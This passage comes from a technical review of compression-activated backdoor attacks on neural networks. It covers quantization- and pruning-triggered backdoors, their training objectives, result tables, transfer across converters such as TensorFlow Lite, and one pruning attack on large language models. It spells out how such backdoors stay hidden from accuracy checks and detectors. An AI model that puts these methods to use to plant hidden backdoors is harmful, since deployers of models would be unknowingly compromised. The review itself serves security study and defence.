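| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 92.6 | 91.9 | 91.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 88.1 ± 19.8 |
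| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.6 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 97.6 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 73.9 ± 31.9 |

Before compression, the released models were at most 0.7 percentage points less accurate than clean ones, and adding the trigger to images lowered their accuracy by at most another 1.3 points. Quantization reduced their accuracy on clean images by no more than 0.5 points, so comparing accuracy before and after conversion would not have alerted a deployer.

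The attack success rates are less uniform. In three of the six settings, the backdoor worked almost every time in all five models. In the other three, success rates varied widely between models. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the mean was 80.0% and the standard deviation was 37.2, which is close to the largest possible for five percentages with that mean. This suggests that the backdoor worked in four models and hardly worked at all in the fifth, so the mean doesn't describe a typical model.

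The final version of the paper, for which Tian and colleagues trained ten models per setting and added medians, supports this reading. The means ranged from 82.7% to 99.9%, but no median was below 97.9%. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 now had a mean of 88.4% and a median of 98.9%. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which had looked perfectly reliable with five models, fell to a mean of 89.7% with a standard deviation of 29.9, while its median was 99.8%. Nine near-perfect models and one complete failure would produce the VGG-16 figures.

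Occasional failures are a minor obstacle for an attacker, who can quantize each model before releasing it and keep only those that work. Tian and colleagues write that an attacker may have to repeat the training and pick the better models. But each model in a setting had a different target class, so the results do not show whether a failure came from chance in training or from a difficult target. An attacker who needs a specific class may have fewer working models to choose from than the averages suggest.

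### A trade-off between accuracy and reliability

The figures in the table come from a variation on the joint objective that Tian and colleagues call the distilled attack. The full-precision model learns to imitate the outputs of a clean model, so that the released model resembles a clean one more closely. The basic objective uses only the correct labels. The quantized loss L₈ is the same in both versions.

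The basic objective, with L₃₂ and L₈ as written above, was more reliable. Its mean attack success rates in the six settings were between 96.6% and 100%, and the largest standard deviation was 6.5 points. However, it reduced clean accuracy more. VGG-16 models trained on CIFAR-10 with the basic objective had 90.4% clean accuracy in full precision, compared with 92.9% for clean models and 92.6% for the distilled attack. A deployer with no clean model for comparison would probably not notice the 2.5-point loss.

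Tian and colleagues attribute the lower reliability to the small changes that quantization makes. Pruning deletes weights, but 8-bit rounding only shifts them slightly, which leaves the attacker less room to make the compressed model behave differently. The straight-through estimator also makes the search for suitable weights less precise. Training must also make the model imitate a clean one, and sometimes it cannot meet all of these objectives. The large spreads fit this explanation, though no experiment separated the effect of the small shifts from that of the estimator.

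### Calibration with unfamiliar images

Tian and colleagues left out the activations, hoping that the backdoor would then work whatever images the deployer used for calibration. To test this, they quantized the same released models again with two other calibration sets of 1,000 images each. One set resembled the training data. For the CIFAR-10 models, it came from CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs but has different classes. For the GTSRB models, it consisted of Chinese traffic signs. The other set contained photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like either training set. The table gives the mean attack success rates in per cent, again from the first version of the paper.

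| Dataset and network | Training images | Similar images | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 94.7 ± 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.0 ± 37.2 | 78.9 ± 36.7 | 68.7 ± 34.0 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 96.1 ± 4.1 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 88.1 ± 19.8 | 79.4 ± 35.6 | 56.5 ± 37.3 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 98.9 ± 1.2 |
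| GTSRB, MobileNet | 73.9 ± 31.9 | 60.4 ± 43.2 | 67.8 ± 32.6 |

Using similar images made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Using house numbers reduced the success rate in every setting, to between 56.5% and 98.9%. MobileNet on GTSRB had a slightly higher success rate with house numbers than with Chinese signs, but the difference means little given five models and such large spreads.

The calibration set affects only the activations, so the quantized weights are the same in all three columns and the drop must come from the activations. Clamping is one plausible cause. If the trigger produces larger activations than the calibration images do, the converter cuts them off at the end of the range, which weakens the signal. Simulating only weight rounding during training may have reduced the attack's dependence on the calibration set but did not remove it. Tian and colleagues report no comparison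 with models trained to include activation rounding, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

The weaker results with house numbers extended beyond a few failed models. In the final version of the paper, the median success rates on GTSRB were 54.5% for VGG-16 and 53.2% for MobileNet, so the backdoor worked only about half the time in a typical model.

An unusual calibration set is not adequate protection, since an attack that works on half of the images with the trigger is still serious. A deployer would also not notice any difference, because clean accuracy varied by no more than about 0.1 points between the three calibration sets.

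### Three attacks with one framework

Hong and colleagues applied the same principle to three kinds of harm. They started with clean trained models and retrained them with an objective of the form

L = l(f(x), y) + λ · Σᵢ Aᵢ.

The first term keeps the full-precision model accurate. Each *A*ᵢ is a malicious term for a copy of the model quantized to *i* bits, and λ sets how much these terms count. Training with several copies at once, such as 8, 7, 6 and 5 bits, prepares one model for deployers who choose different precisions. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2.

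One attack destroys the model's overall accuracy. Its malicious term is

Aᵢ = (5 − l(f̂ᵢ(x), y))²,

which is smallest when the copy's cross-entropy on the true label is 5. At that value, the copy gives the true label a probability of about 0.7%, far below the 10% that even guessing among ten classes would give it. Setting a fixed value also stops the training from increasing the error without limit.

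A more selective attack harms only certain inputs. Hong and colleagues first targeted a whole class by applying the same malicious term only to images of that class. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the chosen class fell from 98.9% in full precision to 0% at 8 bits, while accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Overall accuracy dropped by about nine points, which a careful deployer would notice, but in a task with 200 equally sized classes, losing one class would lower overall accuracy by only half a point. The attack was less dependable on Tiny ImageNet. At 8 bits, it had no effect on the chosen class in ResNet-18 or MobileNetV2, and in AlexNet it also reduced accuracy on the other classes, from 39.3% to 27.1%.

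They then narrowed the target to a single image, with the malicious term

Aᵢ = l(f̂ᵢ(x*), t),

where *x\** is the chosen image and *t* the wrong label that the attacker wants for it. They repeated this for ten CIFAR-10 images from ten different classes. With VGG-16, none of the ten received the wrong label in full precision and all ten did at 8 bits, while overall accuracy stayed at 85.6%. With ResNet-18, the number rose from two to nine. MobileNetV2 resisted at 8 bits, with only one success, but all ten attacks worked at 4 bits. The two early errors in ResNet-18 may have occurred because the objective contains no term that protects the chosen image in the full-precision model.

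Neither the attack on overall accuracy nor the attacks on chosen inputs needs a trigger. The attacker does not have to alter any image after deployment, but must decide during training which inputs to harm. A backdoor is more flexible, because the attacker can later add the mark to any image. For this attack, the malicious term is

Aᵢ = α · l(f(xₜᵣ), y) + β · l(f̂ᵢ(xₜᵣ), t).

This and the first term of the objective cover three of Tian and colleagues' four requirements. The formula doesn't directly protect the fourth, the rounded copy's accuracy on clean images, which depends on rounding being mostly harmless for images without the trigger. At 8 bits, clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.3% in full precision to 91.4% for the ResNet-18 model for CIFAR-10, and from 92.3% to 91.2% for the MobileNetV2 model.

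The next table compares the backdoor with the attack on overall accuracy. Each cell gives percentages at 32, 8 and 4 bits. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, 4 pixels wide for CIFAR-10 and 8 pixels wide for Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Attack on overall accuracy: accuracy left | Backdoor: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 81.2 / 22.3 / 32.7 | 9.6 / 95.9 / 94.2 |
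| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 82.5 / 19.4 / 17.5 | 29.3 / 30.8 / 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.2 / 10.0 / 10.0 | 11.3 / 99.2 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 92.0 / 10.0 / 10.0 | 9.2 / 96.6 / 99.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, AlexNet | 41.4 / 1.9 / 4.8 | 0.5 / 96.0 / 96.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | 41.8 / 0.6 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 99.4 / 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 56.8 / 8.9 / 6.0 | 22.1 / 94.2 / 98.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 42.6 / 2.8 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 96.8 / 97.1 |

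Quantizing the clean versions of these models to 8 bits lowered their accuracy by at most 0.7 points, so the attacker's training caused the losses at 8 bits. The comparison is less clear at 4 bits, because even the clean MobileNetV2 model for Tiny ImageNet fell to 2.0% accuracy, and nobody would deploy it at that precision.

The backdoor worked at 8 bits in seven of the eight cases. It failed for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but the same network had a success rate of 99.4% on Tiny ImageNet, so the network's design alone cannot explain the failure. In two cases, the trigger also had some effect before quantization. On CIFAR-10, a model without a backdoor would have a success rate of roughly 10% if the count includes images that already belong to the target class, but the rate for VGG-16 was 29.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, where chance is only 0.5%, the rate for ResNet-18 was 22.1%. A tester who happened to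 try a white square could have noticed the effect in either model. Hong and colleagues don't report the spread of these results, so it is hard to compare their reliability with that of the means reported by Tian and colleagues.

### One model under several quantization schemes

An attacker rarely knows which converter a deployer will use. Using a separate scale for each filter can protect a deployer from a model trained for one scale per layer, but this protection disappears at low precision. Under separate scales, the attacked ResNet-18 model still had 90.1% accuracy at 5 bits but only 15.8% at 4, where a clean model had 85.8%. The attacked AlexNet and VGG-16 models lost most of their accuracy by 5 bits. When the attacker trained with separate scales, the attack usually worked whether the deployer used separate scales or one per layer, but not at every precision. One ResNet-18 model trained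 this way and quantized with one scale per layer fell to 10.2% accuracy at 8 bits but kept 78.7% at 7. Hong and colleagues measured these results for the attack on overall accuracy, so a backdoor may not behave the same way.

The backdoor was tested against three methods that try to reduce quantization errors. OCS deals with unusually large weights, ACIQ limits unusually large activations, and OMSE chooses scales that minimize the squared error in both weights and activations. The backdoor survived OCS, with a success rate of about 99% at 8 bits and above 70% at 4 bits in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

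The results for the other two methods, ACIQ and OMSE, conflict. For ACIQ at 8 bits, Hong and colleagues give a success rate of 99.4% in the main text and 12.0% in the appendix, apparently for the same network and dataset. For OMSE, they give 25.0% in the main text and 97.7% in the appendix. Different settings may account for part of the gap, since they report that the success rate under OMSE rose from about 25% to 88% when they stopped limiting the activations. The low figure for ACIQ would fit this explanation, because ACIQ also limits activations. ACIQ used separate scales for each channel too, which could have separately weakened the attack. These experiments therefore support transfer to OCS but don't settle whether the attack transfers to ACIQ or OMSE.

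A fourth method uses the Hessian, the sensitivity measure discussed earlier, to reduce errors further. With this method, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 model trained to lose overall accuracy when quantized still fell to 9% at 4 bits. Hong and colleagues did not report testing the backdoor against this method.

Tian and colleagues found much less transfer. PyTorch has separate quantization backends for ARM processors and for x86 processors, which are common in PCs and servers. Backdoors trained for the ARM backend stayed dormant when the researchers quantized the models for x86. They don't give a reason, but a difference in how the backends choose scales could explain it, as in the experiments with layers and filters. Together, the two papers show that an attacker can make a backdoor that activates at several precisions, and under some methods not used in training, but that a backdoor built for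 one converter can fail completely on another.

Hong and colleagues also planted the backdoor through federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model. They found that retraining the whole model on a small set of clean data removed the backdoor.

### How fair is the criticism of Hong and colleagues?

In the final version of their paper, Tian and colleagues write that Hong and colleagues ran no backdoor detection tests and avoided using a calibration set to search for the best activation ranges, which made the attack easier.

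Hong and colleagues did not run detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger. They mention such methods, argue that an attacker could adapt to them, and leave the question for later work. They did consider two other possible signs of a backdoor. The trace of the Hessian did not reliably identify backdoored models. They also checked whether the model's internal activations form unusual clusters, which an earlier detection method looks for. They plotted the activations for 2,000 test images and saw no significant change in the backdoored model. This is weak evidence, because they judged the plots by eye and do not mention adding the trigger to those images.

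The criticism about activation ranges matters more for judging how well the attack works. In their main experiments, Hong and colleagues quantized the activations using one range per layer, but they do not describe a calibration set or a search for the best range. Their description is consistent with the criticism but does not show how their program chose the ranges.

It is harder to establish whether this made the attack easier. The best evidence is the experiment with OMSE, which does search for suitable scales. If the 25.0% figure is correct, a backdoor that worked 99.2% of the time under their usual quantization mostly failed once the converter chose the activation ranges more carefully. The conflicting figure of 97.7% would mean the search made hardly any difference. Tian and colleagues' converter also used such a search, and most of their backdoors still worked, so it does not prevent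 the attack in general.

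## Do the converters used for phones and edge devices activate it?

Both converters that Ma and colleagues tested activated the backdoor. They trained classifiers whose trigger had almost no effect until the classifiers were converted with TensorFlow Lite, Google's tool for phones and embedded devices. The trigger then worked on 98.79% to 100% of the images, depending on the network and dataset. A later version of their paper reports a similar result for PyTorch Mobile. Since then, Google has renamed TensorFlow Lite, and PyTorch has stopped supporting PyTorch Mobile.

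The two-stage training of Ma and colleagues relies on the way TensorFlow Lite turns weights into integers.

### What TensorFlow Lite does to a model

Google's *Post-training quantization* describes several conversion modes. Ma and colleagues chose full-integer quantization, which converts both weights and activations, because it saves the most memory and time and suits microcontrollers.

Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* gives the current rules for the tool, which is now called LiteRT. Weights become integers from −127 to 127, with the zero point fixed at 0. Activations become integers from −128 to 127, with a zero point anywhere in that range. A layer's outputs are often lopsided, for example never negative, and an adjustable zero point lets the integers cover the range that occurs.

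Weights have no movable zero point because it would slow the model down. A layer multiplies activations by weights and adds up the products. Writing *q* for the integers and *z* for the zero points, with *a* for activations and *w* for weights, each product is proportional to

(qₐ − zₐ)(q_w − z_w) = qₐq_w − z_w·qₐ − zₐ·q_w + zₐz_w.

The last two terms do not depend on the image, so the software can calculate them in advance. The term z_w·qₐ changes with every image, and setting z_w to 0 removes it.

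A layer also adds a constant, the bias, to each of its outputs. The converter stores biases as 32-bit integers, with a scale equal to the input's scale times the weights' scale. If these are 0.02 and 0.005, the bias's scale is 0.0001, and a bias of 0.3 is stored as 3,000, which would not fit into 8 bits. The device adds this integer to the 32-bit sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, then reduces the result to 8 bits for the next layer. Rounding changes a bias by at most 0.00005 in this example, which leaves an attacker very little to exploit. Ma and colleagues ignored the biases and used only rounding errors in the weights.

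The scale for the weights is usually their largest absolute value divided by 127. Ma and colleagues describe one scale for each array of weights, whereas Google now specifies a separate scale for each output channel of a convolutional layer. Either way, one extreme weight determines the step size for all weights that share its scale.

### Planting the backdoor, then hiding it

The first stage plants an ordinary backdoor. With *l* again standing for cross-entropy, the full-precision model *f* learns to minimize

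L₁ = Σ l(f(x), y) + Σ l(f(xₜᵣ), t).

The first sum covers the clean training images, and the second covers a small set of images with the trigger, all labelled as the target class. For CIFAR-10, 500 triggered images were enough, compared with 50,000 clean ones. The trigger now works before and after conversion.

In the second stage, the attacker retrains the full-precision model to ignore the trigger:

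L₂ = Σ l(f(x), y) + Σ l(f(xₜᵣ), y).

Only the label in the second sum has changed, from the target class *t* to the true class *y*. Retraining with this loss alone would eventually remove the backdoor from the quantized model too. Ma and colleagues therefore penalize any change in the quantized weights or their scales and set firm limits on how far both can move.

By the end of the first stage, the quantized model already behaves as the attacker wants. The second stage only has to change the full-precision model without changing the quantized one. Unlike joint training, this method never requires the attacker to train the backdoor into a rounded copy of the model.

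### Keeping the integers the same

Ma and colleagues use projected gradient descent to keep the change to each weight and each scale within the limits. After each ordinary training step, this method moves any value that has left its permitted range back to the nearest edge. Researchers often use it to limit the change to each pixel when they make adversarial images, which fool a classifier through changes too small for people to notice.

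The half-step limit on each weight does not always ensure that it still rounds to the same integer. Measured in steps, a weight at 54.0 can move anywhere between 53.5 and 54.5 and still round to 54, but a weight at 54.4 can move up to 54.9, which rounds to 55. The first stage therefore includes an extra loss term that pushes weights towards whole numbers of steps. With this term, the attack success rate changed more smoothly during the second stage.

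The scale must not change at all, so the largest weight must keep its size. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.635, which makes the scale 0.005, and retraining has moved another weight to 0.498. That is 99.6 steps, which rounds to 100. If the largest weight then grows by half a step, to 0.6375, the scale rises by 0.4%. The other weight, still at 0.498, is now 99.2 steps from zero and rounds to 99. The new scale affects every weight that shares it, and those near a rounding boundary get a different integer. Integers that stay the same still convert back to slightly different real values, because they are multiplied by the new scale.

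Ma and colleagues tested looser limits on a ResNet-18 model for CIFAR-10. The backdoor stayed reliably active in the quantized model only when they combined the half-step limit with a fixed scale. Otherwise it weakened as training reduced the trigger's effect on the full-precision model.

### Why they gave up on joint training

Ma and colleagues first tried to train both versions at once, using an objective with the same four terms as Tian and colleagues' objective. In one run with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the quantized model's accuracy on clean images began to fall after about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated severely. Its attack success rate improved over the same period but also fluctuated and never became reliably high. Accuracy and attack success were rarely high together, so there was no good point at which to stop training.

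They attribute this to a conflict between the terms. The two versions have almost the same weights but must classify the same image with the trigger differently. They think this also explains the uneven results that Tian and colleagues had with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Those results do not show that joint training is generally unreliable. Tian and colleagues' basic objective had mean success rates of at least 96.6%, and it resembles what Ma and colleagues tried more closely than the less reliable distilled attack does.

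The choice of layers may explain why the joint method worked for Tian and colleagues but failed for Ma and colleagues. Ma's group attacked every layer, which had also caused problems for Tian's group. Ma's group also simulated the rounding of activations, which Tian's group did not. No experiment has tested these two differences separately.

The published success rates of the two methods are also hard to compare directly because the groups used different converters and partly different networks. Within each setting, Tian and colleagues gave each model a different target class, whereas Ma and colleagues used class 0 in the experiments for which they name a target. Ma and colleagues repeated their attack ten times and describe the variation as negligible. The two-stage method looks more consistent, but part of the difference could come from the choice of targets.

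### Imitating integer arithmetic with floating-point numbers

An attacker who wants to follow the quantized model during training has to run it on many images. Ma and colleagues used a PC with an Intel i7 processor and an Nvidia RTX 3070 graphics card. With the real TensorFlow Lite model, one epoch on CIFAR-10 would have taken more than 83 hours on that PC, and the 100 epochs they used would have taken almost a year.

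Ma and colleagues say that the delay occurs because the PC does not directly support integer-only arithmetic, and that a microcontroller built for this arithmetic would not have the same problem. PC processors can calculate with integers, however, so a likelier cause is that the developers of TensorFlow Lite had optimized its integer routines for phone processors.

Their solution was an emulator that quantizes each number as TensorFlow Lite would but stores the result as a floating-point number, so that 5 becomes 5.0 and the PC can use its fast floating-point routines. The 32-bit format represents every whole number up to about 16.7 million exactly, so this conversion adds no further error. One epoch took about two minutes with the emulator, roughly 2,500 times faster than before, and 100 epochs would take a little over three hours.

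The emulator was essential for joint training, where the loss includes the quantized model's predictions. In the two-stage method, the losses compare only the quantized weights and scales, so the emulator seems to be used mainly to check that the backdoor is still active. Testers can also use an emulator, as Ma and colleagues did when they ran backdoor detectors on their quantized models. The 83 hours are therefore a poor measure of how long it takes to examine a converted model.

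### Results with TensorFlow Lite

Ma and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. ResNet-50 is deeper than any network in the other two early studies. The trigger was a 6-pixel-wide white square in the bottom right corner. After the first stage, the full-precision models had attack success rates between 99.78% and 100%. The table shows the percentages for the second-stage models before and after conversion to 8 bits.

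| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 99.27 | 99.55 | 1.04 | 99.26 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.41 | 99.65 | 0.24 | 100.00 |
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 99.50 | 99.68 | 0.22 | 99.96 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.39 | 92.08 | 0.81 | 99.35 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.93 | 93.47 | 0.63 | 99.71 |
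| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.23 | 93.80 | 0.50 | 99.78 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 98.65 | 98.85 | 0.41 | 98.79 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.67 | 98.68 | 0.25 | 99.84 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-50 | 98.65 | 99.11 | 0.27 | 99.52 |

The attack success rates before conversion are what ordinary mistakes would produce, since even a clean model misclassifies a few images into the target class. The rates are so close to zero that they must exclude images that already belong to the target class, which would otherwise count as successes.

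Checking accuracy is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Before conversion, the backdoored models were within 0.7 percentage points of clean models with the same design, and on CIFAR-10 they were slightly more accurate. Conversion changed their accuracy by up to 0.46 points, compared with at most 0.06 points for the clean models. Accuracy rose in six of the nine backdoored models. This is consistent with how the attack works, since the quantized model keeps the integer weights from the first stage while the full-precision model is trained further. A change of less than half a point, especially an improvement, would hardly alarm a deployer. Google advises users to check the accuracy of a quantized model, and all nine models would pass.

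Ma and colleagues also tried a backdoor that works only on images of one class. In a ResNet-18 model for CIFAR-10, the white square made the model classify cars as aeroplanes but had no such effect on the other classes. The success rate on cars was 0.6% before conversion and 97.5% after. This variant is harder for some detectors to find, even in the quantized model.

### Unfamiliar calibration images and other conversion modes

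The deployer's choice of calibration images made little difference to the backdoor. Ma and colleagues converted a ResNet-18 model for CIFAR-10 three times, calibrating with 100 images from a different dataset each time.

| Calibration images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.69 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.39 | 99.70 |
| GTSRB | 90.89 | 100.00 |

Tian and colleagues had found the opposite, with a weaker backdoor and almost unchanged clean accuracy. The two-stage attack may be less sensitive because it starts from a strong ordinary backdoor. But Ma and colleagues report this test for only one pairing of network and dataset, and Tian and colleagues had seen a moderate drop on that pairing.

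Two other TensorFlow Lite modes also activated backdoors that the attacker had prepared for full-integer quantization. One stores activations as 16-bit integers. The other, dynamic range quantization, computes activation ranges while the model runs and needs no calibration images. Both quantize weights the same way full-integer quantization does. For the three CIFAR-10 networks, attack success rates in these modes were between 99.38% and 99.81%, within 0.05 percentage points of those in the table above. An attacker therefore does not need to know which of the three modes a deployer will choose.

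TensorFlow Lite can also store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. A backdoor prepared for 8-bit integers would probably not activate in that mode, because the rounding is much finer. Near 0.0127, neighbouring 16-bit values are less than 0.00001 apart, while the steps in the earlier 8-bit example were 0.005.

### PyTorch Mobile

For PyTorch Mobile, Ma and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 model for CIFAR-10 and converted it with both of PyTorch's quantization backends, which turn weights into integers in different ways.

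| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 92.58 | 0.70 |
| Quantized for x86 processors | 92.59 | 99.51 |
| Quantized for ARM processors | 92.63 | 99.52 |

This conflicts with the results of Tian and colleagues, whose backdoors for the ARM backend stayed dormant when they used the x86 one. Ma and colleagues list a single full-precision model, which suggests that the same weights worked with both backends, though they do not say so. If so, the result is surprising, because the second stage protects integers calculated with one set of scales, and a backend that chooses other scales would produce other integers. The backdoor would have to survive many such small changes. Ma and colleagues may instead have prepared a separate model for each backend, in which case the experiment shows only that both are open to attack.

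### The tools in 2026

Google renamed TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT in September 2024, when more than 100,000 apps on 2.7 billion devices used it, according to Google's *TensorFlow Lite is now LiteRT* (2024). The old packages still work, but Google adds new features only to LiteRT. LiteRT keeps the old file format and runs existing models (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, *LiteRT*, 2026). An integer model converted years ago should therefore behave as before, including any active backdoor. LiteRT can also convert models from PyTorch and JAX, another machine-learning framework, so users may be converting models trained with different software.

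PyTorch Mobile was still in beta when PyTorch ended active support for it and referred users to its successor, ExecuTorch, a new library for running models on phones and other devices. ExecuTorch 1.0 was released in October 2025. PyTorch's *Introducing ExecuTorch 1.0* (2025) describes it as ready for production and compatible with a wide range of processors.

Ma and colleagues ran their experiments on TensorFlow 2.5 and PyTorch Mobile, so their results do not show whether current tools activate the same backdoors. LiteRT probably does, because its 8-bit format closely resembles the one Ma and colleagues attacked, and the TensorFlow Lite team traced the problem to the general design of post-training quantization. The separate scales for each channel could hinder the attack, but an attacker can run the converter and prepare for them.

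The rounding rule matters more, but Google's specification gives only a formula for converting an integer back into a real number, not a rule for choosing the integer. Rounding to the nearest value is the usual choice, but some newer methods work differently. GPTQ, for example, rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the errors, so many weights may end up with different integers than nearest rounding would give them. An attack prepared for nearest rounding might fail against such a method.

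ExecuTorch is harder to judge from the older results. It supports many kinds of hardware, and if quantization differs between them as it did between the two PyTorch Mobile backends, a test on one would not cover the others. Anyone repeating the attack would need to report the version, backend and quantization settings, and should also test the trigger on the converted model.

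## Can pruning or weight clustering activate it?

Pruning can also activate a backdoor. It deletes parts of a network instead of shifting every weight slightly, so an attacker has larger changes to exploit. When Tian and colleagues pruned classifiers they had trained to carry such a backdoor, the mean attack success rates were between 89.5% and 99.4%. Weight clustering could plausibly have the same effect, but this is an inference from how clustering works, not an experimental result.

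### How small filters can hold a trigger back

Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, which is 0.0025 in the earlier 8-bit example. Pruning sets weights below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.02, for instance, a weight can change by almost 0.02, and the attacker knows the direction beforehand. Weights above the threshold keep their exact values unless the deployer retrains the model. Filter pruning makes an even larger change because it deletes a whole filter and the channel it produces.

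Small filters can offset a response that larger filters produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true class scores 2 points higher than the target class on an image without the trigger. When the white-square trigger is present, a few large filters add a total of 3 to the target's score, and twenty small filters subtract 0.1 each. The trigger then adds only 3 − 20 × 0.1 = 1, so the classifier still predicts the true class. If a deployer prunes the twenty small filters, the trigger adds 3 and the classifier predicts the target class.

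| | Released model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the target's score by the large filters | 3 | 3 |
| Subtracted by the twenty small filters | 2 | 0 |
| Lead of the true class with the trigger | 1 | −1 |
| Lead of the true class without the trigger | 2 | 2 |

The last row assumes that all these filters respond only to the trigger. In a real network, small filters usually contribute to the normal task too, so pruning them lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

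Whether the backdoor activates depends on how much the deployer prunes. If *k* of the small filters remain, the trigger adds 3 − 0.1*k*, which exceeds 2 only when fewer than ten are left. Removing five of them leaves the backdoor dormant. If the deployer prunes so heavily that the large filters disappear too, this would destroy the backdoor, but probably also much of the model's accuracy.

The attack of Tian and colleagues learns its weights through training, so they need not take this form, but the training favours something similar. As with rounding, the program trains the released model together with a compressed copy, using the same four requirements. The copy lacks the filters that pruning would remove, so only the released model's loss can change them during that step. That loss falls when these filters weaken the trigger's effect.

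Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) deliberately built this arrangement into language models in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*. They first trained harmful behaviour into weights that pruning was likely to keep, then trained a much smaller set, which pruning was likely to delete, to cancel it. In many cases, pruning deleted more than 99% of the smaller set. The attack worked on five models of 7 to 9 billion weights and with three pruning methods. In one scenario, up to 99.5% of the pruned models' answers contained content chosen by the attacker. These attacks need no trigger in the input, but they show that weights likely to be deleted can cancel behaviour stored in the rest of the network.

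*Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes an older version of the idea. It studies pruning as a way to remove ordinary backdoors, and considers an attacker who prepares for this defence. The attacker prunes some neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones and then puts the pruned neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes the model removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor intact. This backdoor is active both before and after pruning, whereas in the attack of Tian and colleagues, the parts that pruning removes must also keep the trigger from working beforehand.

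### Predicting what the tool will delete

Tian and colleagues assumed that the deployer would remove the filters with the smallest sum of absolute weights in each layer, a measure called the ℓ1 norm. An attacker can calculate this ranking at any point in training. The number of filters each layer will lose is harder to predict, because the deployer chooses only an overall rate, such as 0.3 for a cut of 30%, and an automatic tool divides the cut among the layers. The tool in these experiments came from NNI, an open-source Microsoft project. It searches for good rates by simulated annealing, which tries random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it proceeds. The tool evaluates each attempt on a set of sample images, in this case 1,000 from the training data.

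The attacker needs the layer rates to train the model, but the tool sets those rates based on the trained model. Running the tool at every training step would avoid this circularity, but each run takes tens of seconds and training takes thousands of steps.

Tian and colleagues therefore predicted the rates. They trained a clean model with the same design, ran the tool on it and used the resulting layer rates to train a backdoored model. If the tool then chose very different rates for the backdoored model, they could train another with the new rates, and repeat this until the predicted rates matched the ones the tool chose. This process is not guaranteed to converge, but for most models the first prediction was close enough.

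The exception was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained with the basic objective. With layer rates predicted from a clean model, the mean attack success rate after pruning was only 73.1%. Repeating the process raised it to 98.2%, while clean accuracy after pruning fell from 90.4% to 89.9%. Errors in the predicted rates probably caused most of the original shortfall.

An attacker may not know the overall rate either. For this case, Tian and colleagues trained the released model against several pruned copies at once. With *n* copies *f̂*₁ to *f̂*ₙ, the compressed part of the loss becomes an average:

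L_pruned(x, y) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ (1 − γ) · l(f̂ᵢ(x), y) + γ · l(f̂ᵢ(xₜᵣ), t) ].

They prepared models for overall rates between 0.3 and 0.5. Each step used three copies of the model, one at the lowest rate, one at the highest, and one at a rate drawn at random from the range. Hong and colleagues used the same principle to prepare a model for several bit widths.

Each layer also needs its own range of pruning rates. Tian and colleagues found these ranges by running the pruning tool on a clean model at overall rates of 0.3 and 0.5. The tool divides the cut among layers differently at each rate, so a layer can lose fewer filters at 0.5 than at 0.3. The researchers therefore used the smaller of the two results as the layer's lower limit.

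The paper sets γ, which balances clean and triggered images, to 0.9 and explains that this gives priority to the normal task because the trigger is easier to learn. In the formula as printed, however, a γ of 0.9 gives priority to the triggered images, so presumably either the formula or the explanation is wrong.

### Results at a known rate

An attacker can sometimes work out the overall rate. Tian and colleagues give the example of a deployer who must fit the model into protected memory with a known limit, such as the 128 MB of Intel's SGX. They trained attacks for known rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which gave similar results, and report the figures for 0.3. The table shows mean percentages for the distilled attack, in which the released model imitates a clean one. Each row covers five models with different target classes, and the last column includes the standard deviation.

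| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before pruning | Clean accuracy after | Triggered accuracy before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.8 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 89.5 ± 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.9 | 91.6 | 93.1 | 96.8 ± 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 92.1 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.0 ± 8.9 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 92.8 ± 6.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 98.4 | 99.4 ± 0.3 |
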